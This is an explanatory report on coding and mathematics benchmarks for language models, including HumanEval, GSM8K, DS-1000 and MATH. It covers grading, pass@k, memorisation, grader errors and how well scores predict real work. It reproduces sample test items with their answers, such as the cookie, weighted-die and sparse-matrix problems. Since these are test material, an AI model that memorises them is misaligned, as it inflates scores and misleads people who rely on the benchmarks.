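# Code-generation and mathematics benchmarks for language models, and how far their scores track real-world capability

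## What a benchmark score is, and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of grading. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each problem is an item, and the automatic procedure that marks an answer right or wrong is the grader. A model's score is normally the percentage of items it gets right. Many of the best-known benchmarks come from programming and mathematics, largely because a computer can grade the answers by running a program and checking its output, or by comparing a final answer with a stored one.

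A modern model release includes more than 40 benchmarks, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). Before the release, the developer runs the same tests many times to track training and choose which version to ship. Customers, journalists and governments then read the published scores as evidence of what the model could do at work.

### One coding item and one mathematics item

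*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems from OpenAI. One of the easiest problems gives the model the function name incr_list, a one-line description (return the list with every element increased by 1) and two examples, including [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4]. The model has to write the body of the function, which can be done in one line.

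To grade the answer, a computer runs it against tests that the model does not see. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per item on average, and the code has to pass all of them. The code runs in a sealed-off environment because it can do damage. Before this approach caught on, researchers mostly compared the text of the model's program with a human-written reference solution. That works badly for code, because two programs can do the same job and share hardly any text. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did.

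The mathematics item comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems also published by OpenAI, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? Four times two makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

Here the grader uses exact match, which passes an answer if it equals the stored one after the software has removed differences of formatting. *ShopX* (2026), a report on a model for online shopping, describes one such procedure. The software takes the last number in the model's reply, strips any commas and dollar signs, and compares the result with the stored answer. Nobody checks the working, so a model that added Beth's 4 and 2 would also get 6 and pass. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the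 right answer through flawed reasoning. A reply that correctly finds 6 but ends by mentioning that Beth baked 96 cookies would fail, because the software would take 96 as the answer. A wrong answer that the grader accepts is a false pass, and a right answer that it rejects is a false fail.

### Scores from more than one try

A language model generates text partly at random, so it may solve an item on one try and miss it on the next. Researchers usually report this as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

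One could estimate pass@k by drawing k answers per item and checking whether any of them passes, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of answers, n, and count how many pass, c. For each item they then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one pass. The benchmark's score is the average over all items.

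Suppose that a model gives 10 answers to an item and 3 of them pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five answers out of ten, and 21 of them use only the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. (The tempting shortcut of treating the tries as five independent draws with a 30 percent chance each gives 0.832. Chen and colleagues warn against it, because on average it comes out too low.)

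The model is the same in both calculations, but the user gets different help. A pass@5 of 0.917 applies to someone who receives five answers and can tell a good one from a bad one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k answers when an "oracle" that knows the tests picks it. A programmer who wants one suggestion has no such oracle, so the success rate is still 0.30 unless there is some other way to choose.

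A version of OpenAI's coding model Codex solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with a single try, and 77.5 percent with 100 tries when the tests picked the winning answer. When OpenAI instead picked the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability, without consulting the tests, the figure was 44.5 percent. This method kept about a sixth of the gain from repeated tries.

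The gap was as wide in early work at Google. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) gave their largest model 80 tries at each of a set of beginner's programming tasks. The model solved 58 percent of the tasks at least once, but only 17 percent of its individual answers passed. They defend the higher figure by arguing that a user could run the tests and discard the failures. That is fair when the user already has tests that cover the task, but many users do not.

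### The early tests that set the format

HumanEval has 164 items, all written by hand because Codex had been trained on code from GitHub, the public code-sharing site, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Most items ask for one short function, and Chen and colleagues compare some of them to simple software interview questions.

The Google tasks form a benchmark called MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Workers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems. A problem is usually a single sentence with three tests, and half of the reference solutions are no longer than five lines. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes the tests that the code must pass in the prompt.

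*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more ambitious benchmark of 10,000 problems from programming sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. The problem descriptions average 293 words, and problems in the test half have an average of 21.2 tests each. The best model in the paper passed every test on about 1 percent of the problems.

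GSM8K contains 8,500 problems written by people, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them, but the models of 2021 did poorly. A model trained with the team's method would have needed 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to score 80 percent, according to what they called a naive extrapolation.

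Other benchmarks grade answers in the same two ways. DS-1000, which covers data-science programming, runs the model's code, and MATH, which covers contest mathematics, compares the model's final answer with a reference answer.

Leading developers have mostly stopped reporting scores on the early coding tests for their flagship models. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for published scores of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and found none on HumanEval, MBPP or a 500-item subset of MATH. The Indian developer Sarvam AI did report these scores, including 92.1 on HumanEval and 92.7 on MBPP for a fairly small model. Scores this high suggest saturation, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. Agarwal and Jain caution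 that a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost, or because another test makes the product look better.

The old tests are still used to evaluate base models, which have been through the first, long stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from a leading Chinese developer, reports scores of 79.4 on HumanEval and 93.0 on GSM8K for its base model, and lists neither MBPP nor APPS. The model's backbone has 552 billion parameters, about an eighteen-thousandth of the number required by the 2021 extrapolation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a much smaller model, covers HumanEval, MBPP and GSM8K, but not APPS. *No Second Run* (2026) also uses HumanEval for base models, averaging over four answers per item.

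These benchmarks still distinguish between small base models. In the comparison in *Think Twice* (2026), such models' scores range from 7.9 to 53.1 percent on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests per item.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Many countries, for example, make learner drivers sit a theory test. If the licensing authority says that this test measures knowledge of the rules of the road, its construct validity is lower when some candidates have bought the list of questions, or when others know the rules well but struggle with the language of the test.

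Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast an outcome outside the test, such as how many crashes a candidate has in the first year on the road. It is separate from how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A theory test might measure knowledge of the rules very well but forecast crashes badly, if most crashes come from speed and tiredness. Insurers set prices by the driver's age because it helps to forecast crashes, even though it doesn't measure knowledge.

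Psychologists developed these ideas for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied them to language-model benchmarks. The review narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine specialists then recorded what each paper set out to measure, and how. The review treats predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, but this report separates them to make it easier to see which one a piece of evidence supports.

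Of the papers, 78.2 percent define the ability they test, but 47.8 percent of those definitions are of abilities with no agreed meaning in the field. About two benchmarks in five therefore have a widely accepted definition. In 53.4 percent of the papers, there is evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Only 16.0 percent use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10 percent use complete real-world tasks. The share that compare their benchmark with a more realistic setting, 31.2 percent, is probably the most useful figure for anyone who wants to judge from a score how well a model would do real work.

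These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some influential ones.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example. They find it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they doubt that the score can be taken as a measure of logical reasoning in general. The items also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated out how much each skill contributes to the score.

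### From a high score to useful work

The people who build benchmarks are often the first to interpret scores this broadly. Hendrycks and colleagues compared APPS to the way companies assess candidates for programming jobs, and wrote that a high score would indicate, among other things, an ability to "understand human intent".

A benchmark score can help predict how a model will do on problems outside that benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, and found that two underlying numbers per model account for over 90 percent of the variation on the benchmarks that the models share. Models that do well in contest mathematics also tend to do well on SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to reported problems in real software, so results on short problems carry information about results on longer ones. But every column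 in their table is a benchmark, so these correlations alone don't show that scores predict performance in everyday work.

Take a company's data team that has to choose between two models. Model A scores 80 percent on a data-science benchmark and model B scores 60 percent, and the team picks A because it expects to finish more analyses that way. Its reasoning rests on four premises:

1. The tasks resemble the work. The items call for the skills that the team's analyses call for, in something like the same mix, including whatever has to happen before and after someone writes the code.
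2. A pass means the work is right. Code that satisfies the grader would also satisfy a competent colleague who checked it.
3. The pass came from ability and not memory. The model worked the answer out, and would do as well on a new problem of the same kind, instead of recalling a solution from its training data.
4. Score differences show up in outcomes. The 20 points between A and B turn into something that the team would notice, such as more analyses finished or fewer mistakes in them.

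The same premises apply in mathematics, where research questions replace the analyses, proofs replace the code, and the outcome is newly proved results.

Whether benchmark problems resemble real work, whether answers are marked correctly and whether scores reflect real ability are questions of construct validity, which researchers can investigate by examining the problems, the graders and the training data. Whether scores predict outcomes is a question of predictive validity, and evidence for it has to come from records of completed work. Scores could fail to predict outcomes even if the other three conditions held. For example, a team that spends most of its week waiting for data may finish no more analyses with a better model. Scores could also predict outcomes without resembling real work, if a set of toy problems happened to rank models in the same order as real work does.

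## How DS-1000 was built and what it measures

Early coding benchmarks used exercises and contest puzzles, largely because tests for those already existed or were easy to write. In *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) warned of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers work on problems that are easy to grade but of little practical use. They started with questions that programmers had posted on StackOverflow, a public question-and-answer site, and set them up so that a computer could grade the answers. The benchmark has 1,000 items on data science in Python, which involves cleaning, analysing and plotting data and fitting statistical models. Lai, Li and colleagues mainly wanted to meet the first of the data team's four premises, that the tasks resemble the work, though they also took precautions on grading and memorisation.

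### From StackOverflow questions to gradable items

Five of the authors, all computer science students who knew data science, spent about 1,200 hours building the benchmark. They searched StackOverflow for questions about seven libraries (packages of ready-made code) and kept those with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. More than 26,000 questions about Pandas alone met these criteria. The team ranked the questions by votes and views, adjusted for the extra time older questions had to collect them, and randomly sampled 4,500.

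Annotators then scored each question in the pool on whether it had an input-output example, a clear description, practical use, a task that seemed hard for a model, and an answer that a computer could grade. The team kept 451 of the top-ranked questions. It excluded more than half of the original questions because they asked for an explanation or general information, and it also left out questions about hardware, software errors and exact running times. DS-1000 therefore covers questions that a short piece of code can answer, weighted towards those that looked hard for the models of 2022, so its scores don't estimate the share of all StackOverflow questions that a model could answer.

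Few of these questions included everything needed to run an answer. The team added code that loads the libraries and sets up the data the user described, and specified which variable should hold the result. Many plotting questions came with a picture, which the coding models of the time could not read, so the team rewrote these questions as short written instructions such as "Plot y over x and show blue dashed grid lines". Reference solutions came from popular replies, some of which were wrong. For example, one user wanted the names of columns that contain "spike" but don't match it exactly, and the reply with the most votes did not exclude exact matches.

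The team made the tests by converting the users' own examples and writing further cases by hand. Many questions have more than one right output because of rounding, random numbers or a free choice of chart colours, so the team wrote comparisons that allow for these differences. About a fifth of the items also have a surface-form constraint, a rule about the code itself, such as a ban on loops.

The team then altered many of the items so that a model could not pass by recalling an answer from the web. At least three reviewers who knew the library checked each item. The team also tested the grader on programs known to be wrong, including solutions to a different version of the same item, and improved it until it rejected them.

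DS-1000 consists of 451 original questions and 549 variants of them. Of the variants, 152 are surface perturbations, which change the wording or layout but not the reference solution. Another 235 are semantic perturbations, which change the task without making it harder, for instance by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. The other 162 are difficult rewrites, which combine several changes or add a harder requirement. The variants are only a partial defence against memorisation, because 45 percent of the items are the original questions.

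| Library | Main use | Items | Share with a surface-form constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | Tables of data | 291 | 12.0% |
| NumPy | Arrays of numbers | 220 | 36.4% |
| Matplotlib | Charts | 155 | 0% |
| Scikit-learn | Machine learning | 115 | 27.8% |
| SciPy | Scientific computing | 106 | 17.9% |
| PyTorch | Neural networks | 68 | 27.9% |
| TensorFlow | Neural networks | 45 | 20.0% |

The average DS-1000 item has a 140-word description, 1.6 tests and a 3.6-line reference solution. The average HumanEval item has a 23-word description, 7.7 tests and a 6.3-line solution. Lai and colleagues explain that DS-1000 has fewer tests per item because a test input in data science may be a whole table or a trained classifier, which takes more effort to prepare than a number.

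### One item, and why its tests are not enough

One of the published SciPy items is about sparse matrices, which are grids of numbers that are mostly zero. SciPy can save memory by not storing the zeros. A user wants to remove the diagonal of such a matrix and has tried the command setdiag, which sets the diagonal entries to zero. But those zeros stay in storage, so a two-by-two matrix of ones still has four stored entries when it should have two. Converting the matrix to a full grid and back would remove them, but the user asks for a way to avoid the conversion.

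The model receives the question, including the user's pasted output, and a few lines of code that create the matrix b. A marker shows where the missing code belongs. The reference solution is two commands, b.setdiag(0) followed by b.eliminate_zeros().

The grader runs the model's code on two matrices and checks that b has the right type, values and number of stored entries. A program that used the forbidden conversion to a full grid and back would pass these checks, because it produces the same matrix. It would also finish instantly on matrices this small, but with a million rows and a million columns, the full grid would have a trillion entries and take up about 8 terabytes. The grader therefore also inspects the code and rejects four ways of writing the conversion, including .toarray() and .todense().

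Bans on loops have a similar purpose. NumPy can apply an operation to a whole array at once, which is usually much faster than a Python loop over its elements. Both methods give the same output, and the tests are too small for the difference in speed to matter.

The constraint in the SciPy item enforces something the user asked for. This is less clear in a NumPy item whose user wants random numbers from a log-uniform distribution (one in which the logarithms of the numbers are evenly spread). The grader uses a statistical test to compare 10,000 of the model's numbers with 10,000 from the reference solution. It also forbids "for" and "while" loops, which the user never mentions. An experienced colleague would probably prefer code without a loop, but a program with one fails even though it would still give the user valid numbers.

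### The numpy-100 experiment

Lai and colleagues tested whether memorization was a real danger before they altered their problems. They used numpy-100, a set of 100 short NumPy exercises and solutions that GitHub users had copied more than 4,700 times. Codex-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex and the best public system they tested, gave ten answers to each of 20 selected exercises.

One exercise is to find the position of the 100th element in a 6 by 7 by 8 array. For a surface perturbation, the team reworded this as "I need to find the index of the 100th element", or asked the model to complete a function that does the same job. For a semantic perturbation, they asked for the 99th element, which anyone who can solve the original can find by changing one number.

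Codex-002 got 72.5 percent of its answers right on the original exercises, 50.8 percent after surface perturbations and 23.6 percent after semantic ones. In 36 percent of the cases where the meaning had changed, it still gave the answer to the original exercise. If that figure counts individual answers, as the success rates do, they make up nearly half of its failures on the semantic perturbations.

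The old answers are the strongest evidence of memorisation, because a model that had not been trained on the exercise would be unlikely to write code for the 100th element when the question specifies the 99th. The drop after rewording is harder to interpret, since a model that is unreliable with NumPy could fail on an unfamiliar phrasing or layout without having memorised anything. The experiment is also small, and the exercises were an extreme case of widely copied web material. It shows that memorisation can greatly inflate a score, but gives little indication of how much it inflates scores on other benchmarks.

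On DS-1000 itself the effect was much weaker. Codex-002 scored 53.2 percent on the original versions of the items given surface perturbations and 49.8 percent on the altered versions. For semantic perturbations, the score fell from 47.2 to 38.2 percent. Lai and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised some StackOverflow solutions, but that the web contains fewer copies of them. Difficult rewrites cut the score from 46.8 to 21.0 percent, as intended. The altered items have also been public since 2022, so they offer less protection against memorisation by newer models. Researchers have developed other tests for contamination since then.

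### The grader check and the first scores

To find out how often the grader was wrong, the team took ten items from each library, collected 40 answers to each from Codex-002, and reviewed all 2,800 answers by hand. Of the answers the grader had accepted, 1.8 percent were wrong, and of those it had rejected, 0.5 percent were right.

At these rates, a model that passes 433 of 1,000 items would have about eight false passes and three false fails, which would shift its score by around half a point. The errors were concentrated in a few of the 70 items. Four had at least one false pass, and four had at least one false fail. Other researchers had found false passes on 60 percent of APPS problems, although Lai and colleagues caution that this figure and theirs come from different models and methods.

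This is better evidence than most benchmarks of the time could offer, but it covers only one model's mistakes. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be subtler and more likely to pass an average of 1.6 tests, so the 1.8 percent figure may not hold for the models of 2026.

The first scores ranged from 7.4 percent, for an open model called InCoder-6B, to 43.3 percent for Codex-002. Results varied widely by library, with Codex-002 solving 30.1 percent of the Pandas items and 57.0 percent of the Matplotlib ones. Its overall score was 43.3 percent when the prompt included the code on both sides of the gap, but 39.2 percent when the prompt included only the code before the gap and described the rest in words.

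### Scores since 2022

The top score on the DS-1000 project's own leaderboard, *DS1000*, is 59.9 percent, for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The leaderboard lists no models from 2025 or 2026. The best documented scores since then come from AstaBench, a collection of 11 benchmarks for scientific work from the Allen Institute for AI. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) set aside 100 DS-1000 items for practice and used the other 900 for the test.

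AstaBench tests agents, which are models that use tools to work in steps. A harness is the software that runs the model and gives it these tools. In AstaBench they include a Python notebook, so an agent can test and correct its code before submitting it, whereas the models of 2022 had to answer without running any code.

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports the leaderboard as it stood on 20 November 2026. All the entries below except Borthwick's own agent use a simple harness called ReAct.

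| Model or agent | Score | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Borthwick's agent, which combines several models | 87.3% | 5.4 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 24.7 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.7% | 5.0 cents |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 4.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.6% | 5.8 cents |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 2.1 cents |
| o3 | 74.9% | 1.0 cent |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 1.0 cent |

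No leaderboard entry uses the newest models of late 2026, so a higher score is probably possible, but there isn't much room left. The four best single models are within 1.2 points of one another, or about 11 items out of 900.

Borthwick's agent shows how much a score can depend on the harness. It has models from three companies write an answer each, runs all the answers, and accepts a result if most of them agree. Otherwise, it consults more models or has one judge the answers. It also rewrites loops, because of what Borthwick calls the benchmark's "hidden style rules". Another AI model designed this program through repeated trials on the practice items, and Borthwick doesn't claim that it would work on other tasks. A much cheaper agent from the same project relies on a single call to GPT-5.4 and doesn't run its code. It scored 73.7 percent, ten points less than GPT-5.4 in ReAct. The two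 setups differ in other ways too, but some of the rise in scores since 2022 surely comes from letting models check their work.

Published DS-1000 scores for GPT-4o alone range from 16.8 percent in AstaBench, with a harness called Smolagents Coder, to 59.9 percent on the project's leaderboard. In between are the 43.7 percent with ReAct and about 51 percent in *DomAgent* (2026), a study of code generation for specialised fields. The versions of GPT-4o may differ, and the project simplified the benchmark's format in April 2024, according to a copy of its notes on the Ecosyste.ms page *DS-1000 Data Science Code Generation*. Even so, anyone comparing two DS-1000 scores has to check that they come from the same set-up.

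AstaBench's maintainers submitted the ReAct and Smolagents entries. The other entries come from the institute, outside researchers such as Borthwick, and Distyl AI, which sells an agent called Button (83.6 percent). None of these recent figures come from leading developers. They may still run DS-1000 internally or include it in some of their reports, but the public record of DS-1000 scores now depends on others.

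### Longer tasks and tidier prompts

*DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, makes the most direct criticism of DS-1000. It argues that DS-1000's solutions are too short to represent real programming, that it has too few tests, and that its prompts suffer from "excessive verbosity, informal language, and ambiguity in requirements".

They illustrate this with a PyTorch item. The user is training a model to label the parts of an image and has tried to write a function that measures its errors. The prompt includes the whole failed function, with the comment "this looks wrong", and two error messages. The solution is to call an existing PyTorch function. They compare this with a DSCodeBench item in which the model being tested has to write a different error measure in several steps, from a description that specifies the inputs, the output and the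 calculation.

DSCodeBench also has 1,000 items, but its reference solutions average 22.5 lines and each item has 200 tests by default. The team used code from DS-1000 and StackOverflow answers as search terms to find longer programs on GitHub. After filtering more than 800,000 candidates, they had a language model write a program to generate the tests, and then a description of what the code does. Four authors checked and edited the results.

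GPT-4o scored 20.2 percent on DSCodeBench and 45.1 percent on DS-1000, both averaged over three runs. The ranking of libraries also differed. Charts were the easiest category for Codex-002 on DS-1000, but GPT-4o solved only 7.3 percent of DSCodeBench's Matplotlib items. DS-1000 accepts a chart that has the requested features, while DSCodeBench requires the image to be similar enough to a reference image.

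Ouyang and colleagues also argue that their benchmark is more reliable than DS-1000 because larger models in the same family do better on it. When they ran DS-1000, the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model scored 13.6 percent, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 17.2 percent. A small Qwen model scored 0.5 percent. They attribute these results partly to models returning nothing or using the wrong format.

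But the same 33-billion-parameter model scores 45.4 percent on the DS-1000 project's leaderboard, where the base versions of DeepSeek-Coder improve steadily with size, from 17.5 to 31.1 to 41.7 percent. The irregular pattern therefore seems to come largely from how Ouyang and colleagues prompted the models or extracted their answers. That weakens their argument about size, but it is also a weakness of DS-1000 that the same model can lose 30 points in this way. The leaderboard has similar oddities. For example, the largest Code Llama model scores 39.8 percent in its base version and 8.7 percent after training to follow instructions. A low score on DS-1000 can mean that a model doesn't know the library, or that it didn't fill the gap in the required form.

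The complaint about short solutions is fair. A data team needs both four-line answers and 25-line programs, and someone who can write the first may not be able to write the second. The complaint about the number of tests is weaker than the gap between 200 and 1.6 suggests. Checking accepted answers by hand is a better way to judge a grader than counting its tests, and DS-1000's grader did well in such a check.

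Lai and colleagues take the opposite view on prompts. They chose natural questions because people who need help do paste in broken code and error messages, and working out what they want is part of the task. The descriptions in DSCodeBench come from existing code. Someone who could write such a description would already have made most of the decisions, which is often the harder part of the work.

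The conference version of *DSCodeBench*, published by Ouyang, Huang and colleagues in 2026, increased the average task description from 276 to 474 words and included the logic of the solution. GPT-4o's score rose from 20.2 to 39.2 percent, although the solutions were no shorter. Other details also changed, but many of the earlier failures seem to have come from missing information. With the steps spelled out, the longer tasks were only a little harder for GPT-4o than the untidy short ones.

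An untidy prompt can still contain everything a careful reader needs, as the SciPy question does, and such prompts make the benchmark more realistic. If a prompt leaves out a requirement, as the NumPy item does with its ban on loops, the model has to guess, and a wrong guess counts as a failure. In real use, the model could ask the user what they meant, or the user could reply that the code was too slow. Lai and colleagues rewrote questions to make them specific enough to test, so missing requirements should be less common than on StackOverflow, but the NumPy item shows that they still occur.

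DS-1000 is the closer match for a team that wants help with short questions about familiar libraries, while DSCodeBench is closer to writing a function from a detailed specification. Both leave out most of the other work in an analysis, such as finding the right files or deciding what to calculate.

### Old library versions

Code that works in one version of a data-science library can crash in another. Lai and colleagues therefore fixed the library versions at the latest ones that could run on Python 3.7.10, including Pandas 1.3.5, NumPy 1.21.6 and TensorFlow 2.10.0. This keeps the tests stable, but a pass shows only that the code works with software from 2022. Python 3.7 stopped receiving security fixes in June 2023.

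DS-1000 runs answers with Pandas 1.3.5, so its results can differ from those on newer versions. Pandas 2.0 removed DataFrame.append, which adds rows to a table, so an answer that uses it can pass DS-1000 but crash on a current version. Pandas 2.1 added DataFrame.map, which applies a function to every cell, so an answer that uses it works today but fails on the benchmark.

DS-1000 runs code in an old software environment, so a model that has learned mainly from recent code is at a disadvantage unless the prompt tells it which versions to use. An agent that can run its code in that environment will see the error and can switch to an older command. Some answers that fail the benchmark would work for a team with current software, and some that pass would not, but the score doesn't show how many there are of each.

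## How MATH was built and what it measures

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The answers to these problems stay the same, whereas a library update can break code that once passed DS-1000. The researchers wanted to measure problem-solving ability, which they defined as analysing a problem, picking useful techniques from a large stock and chaining them together to reach an answer. They noted that models could already do plain calculation.

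The problems in MATH come from decades of contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, a harder exam for the strongest high-school students. There are 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has a worked solution that ends with the final answer in a box. The text is in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, and the diagrams are written as code in a drawing language, so a model that reads only text can still attempt geometry.

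MATH covers seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Problems are rated from level 1 to level 5 within each subject, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. A level 5 prealgebra problem can therefore be easier than a level 3 precalculus problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that routine school methods are not enough for most of the problems. This seems too strong, since roughly half of the 20 test problems in their appendix could come from an ordinary textbook. In one, students must find the number other than 15 whose square is 225.

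### Grading one problem

Another of the 20 involves a die weighted so that the chance of rolling each number is proportional to the number, which makes a 2 twice as likely as a 1. The task is to find the expected value of a roll as a common fraction. If the chance of a 1 is p, the six chances add up to 21p, so p is 1/21. The expected value is the sum of each number times its chance, which is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 + 36)/21 = 91/21 = 13/3.

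The grader compares the boxed answer in the model's reply with the stored answer. Exact matching only works if the same answer is always written the same way, so the team wrote the stored answers to fixed rules. For example, polynomials run from the highest power to the lowest, and probabilities are simplified fractions. The grader also ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, accepts polynomial factors in any order, and treats common equivalents such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

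The answer to the die problem is 13/3, so a model that boxed 4.33 would rightly fail for rounding. A model that boxed 26/6 would also fail if the grader compared only text, although the two fractions are equal.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues used a more lenient grader for Minerva, a family of Google models. It uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check whether the difference between the model's answer and the reference answer simplifies to zero. This raised the middle-sized Minerva's score from 26.5 to 27.6 percent, or by about 55 of 5,000 problems, with the same model answers. The grader also deletes many units before comparing answers, so "3 feet" would match "3 inches". This probably matters little, because most problems specify the unit.

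### Right answers from wrong arguments

As with GSM8K, the grader checks only the final answer, not the working. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a possible consequence with a problem that asks for the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive, a > b and ab = 8.

Because ab = 8, the top of the fraction equals (a − b)² + 16, and the expression becomes (a − b) + 16/(a − b). The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so this sum is at least 2 × √16 = 8. It reaches 8 when a − b = 4.

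GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, also boxed 8, so exact match gives its solution full marks despite the errors in it. The solution starts by assuming that the square root of the expression is at least (a + b)/2, which is false because at the minimum the square root is about 2.8 and (a + b)/2 is about 3.5. It then substitutes s for a + b, drops a denominator, and sets s²/2 + 2s² equal to 8. At the minimum s² is 48, so that sum is actually 120.

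Lewkowycz and colleagues read the middle-sized Minerva's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level, and estimate that 8 percent of its right answers on the benchmark came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5 percent at level 1 and 30 percent at level 5. These figures are rough because the samples were small, but they suggest that a score on the hardest problems overstates how often a model of similar strength could explain its answer.

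### Six students and 20 problems

For a human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and one who was indifferent to it got 13. Two who liked it got 14 and 15. A former USA Mathematical Olympiad participant and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist each got 18. The medallist's two mistakes were small arithmetic errors.

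Twenty problems are too few to establish the medallist's 90 percent as the level of a human expert, though people have since quoted it that way. If the 20 are a random sample of the test set, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 68 to 99 percent for the medallist, who got 18 right, and 19 to 64 percent for the student who got 8. The test also did not distinguish the medallist from someone with a lesser record, and at three minutes per problem it partly measured speed. All six participants studied computer science, and four had co-written the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues offered the comparison only as a rough guide, and said that an expert with enough time should get everything right.

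### The 2021 scores and the forecast of 10^35 parameters

Models did far worse than any of the students, scoring from 3.0 to 6.9 percent. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest after the team trained it on millions of practice exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had none of that training but was given eight solved examples, and it scored 5.2 percent.

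Asking GPT-2 to write out its steps before answering lowered its MATH score from 6.9 to 5.3 percent. The researchers suspected that an early mistake caused errors in the later steps. A smaller GPT-2 that received the entire reference solution except the final answer answered only about 40 percent of the problems correctly.

Size seemed to help very little. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if accuracy kept rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, a model would need around 10^35 of them to reach 40 percent. Their GPT-2 results are enough to reproduce the figure. The smallest version, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4 percent, so a 15-fold increase in size had brought 1.5 points, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. The line is

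accuracy = 6.9 + 1.28 × log10(N / 1.5 billion)

where N is the number of parameters. Getting from 6.9 to 40 takes another 33.1 points, which is about 26 tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion multiplied by ten 26 times is roughly 10^35.

An extrapolation this long is extremely sensitive to its starting points. If the largest GPT-2 had scored 7.9 percent instead of 6.9, the same method would have given about 10^24 parameters instead of 10^35. Both sizes are far out of reach, and the team concluded that progress would need new algorithms, not just bigger models.

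### How models passed 40 percent

Minerva passed 40 percent on MATH in 2022. To build it, Lewkowycz and colleagues took three sizes of PaLM, a general Google model, and trained each further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They then showed the model four problems with worked solutions and had it write out its own steps.

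The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8 percent on MATH. The straight line from 2021 predicts about 10 percent for a model of that size, which is close, although PaLM, unlike GPT-2, was not trained on MATH's problems. Minerva has the same number of parameters and scored 33.6 percent.

Lewkowycz and colleagues raised the largest Minerva model's score further, to 50.3 percent, by sampling 64 solutions per problem and taking the most common final answer. Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so incorrect solutions tend to give different answers, while correct ones give the same answer. The middle-sized model, about a third of the size of GPT-3, reached 43.4 percent with 256 solutions per problem.

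Choosing the solution the model gave the highest probability, as OpenAI had done with Codex, helped much less than voting. On the middle-sized model, it gained 2 points over a single random solution, while voting gained 20.

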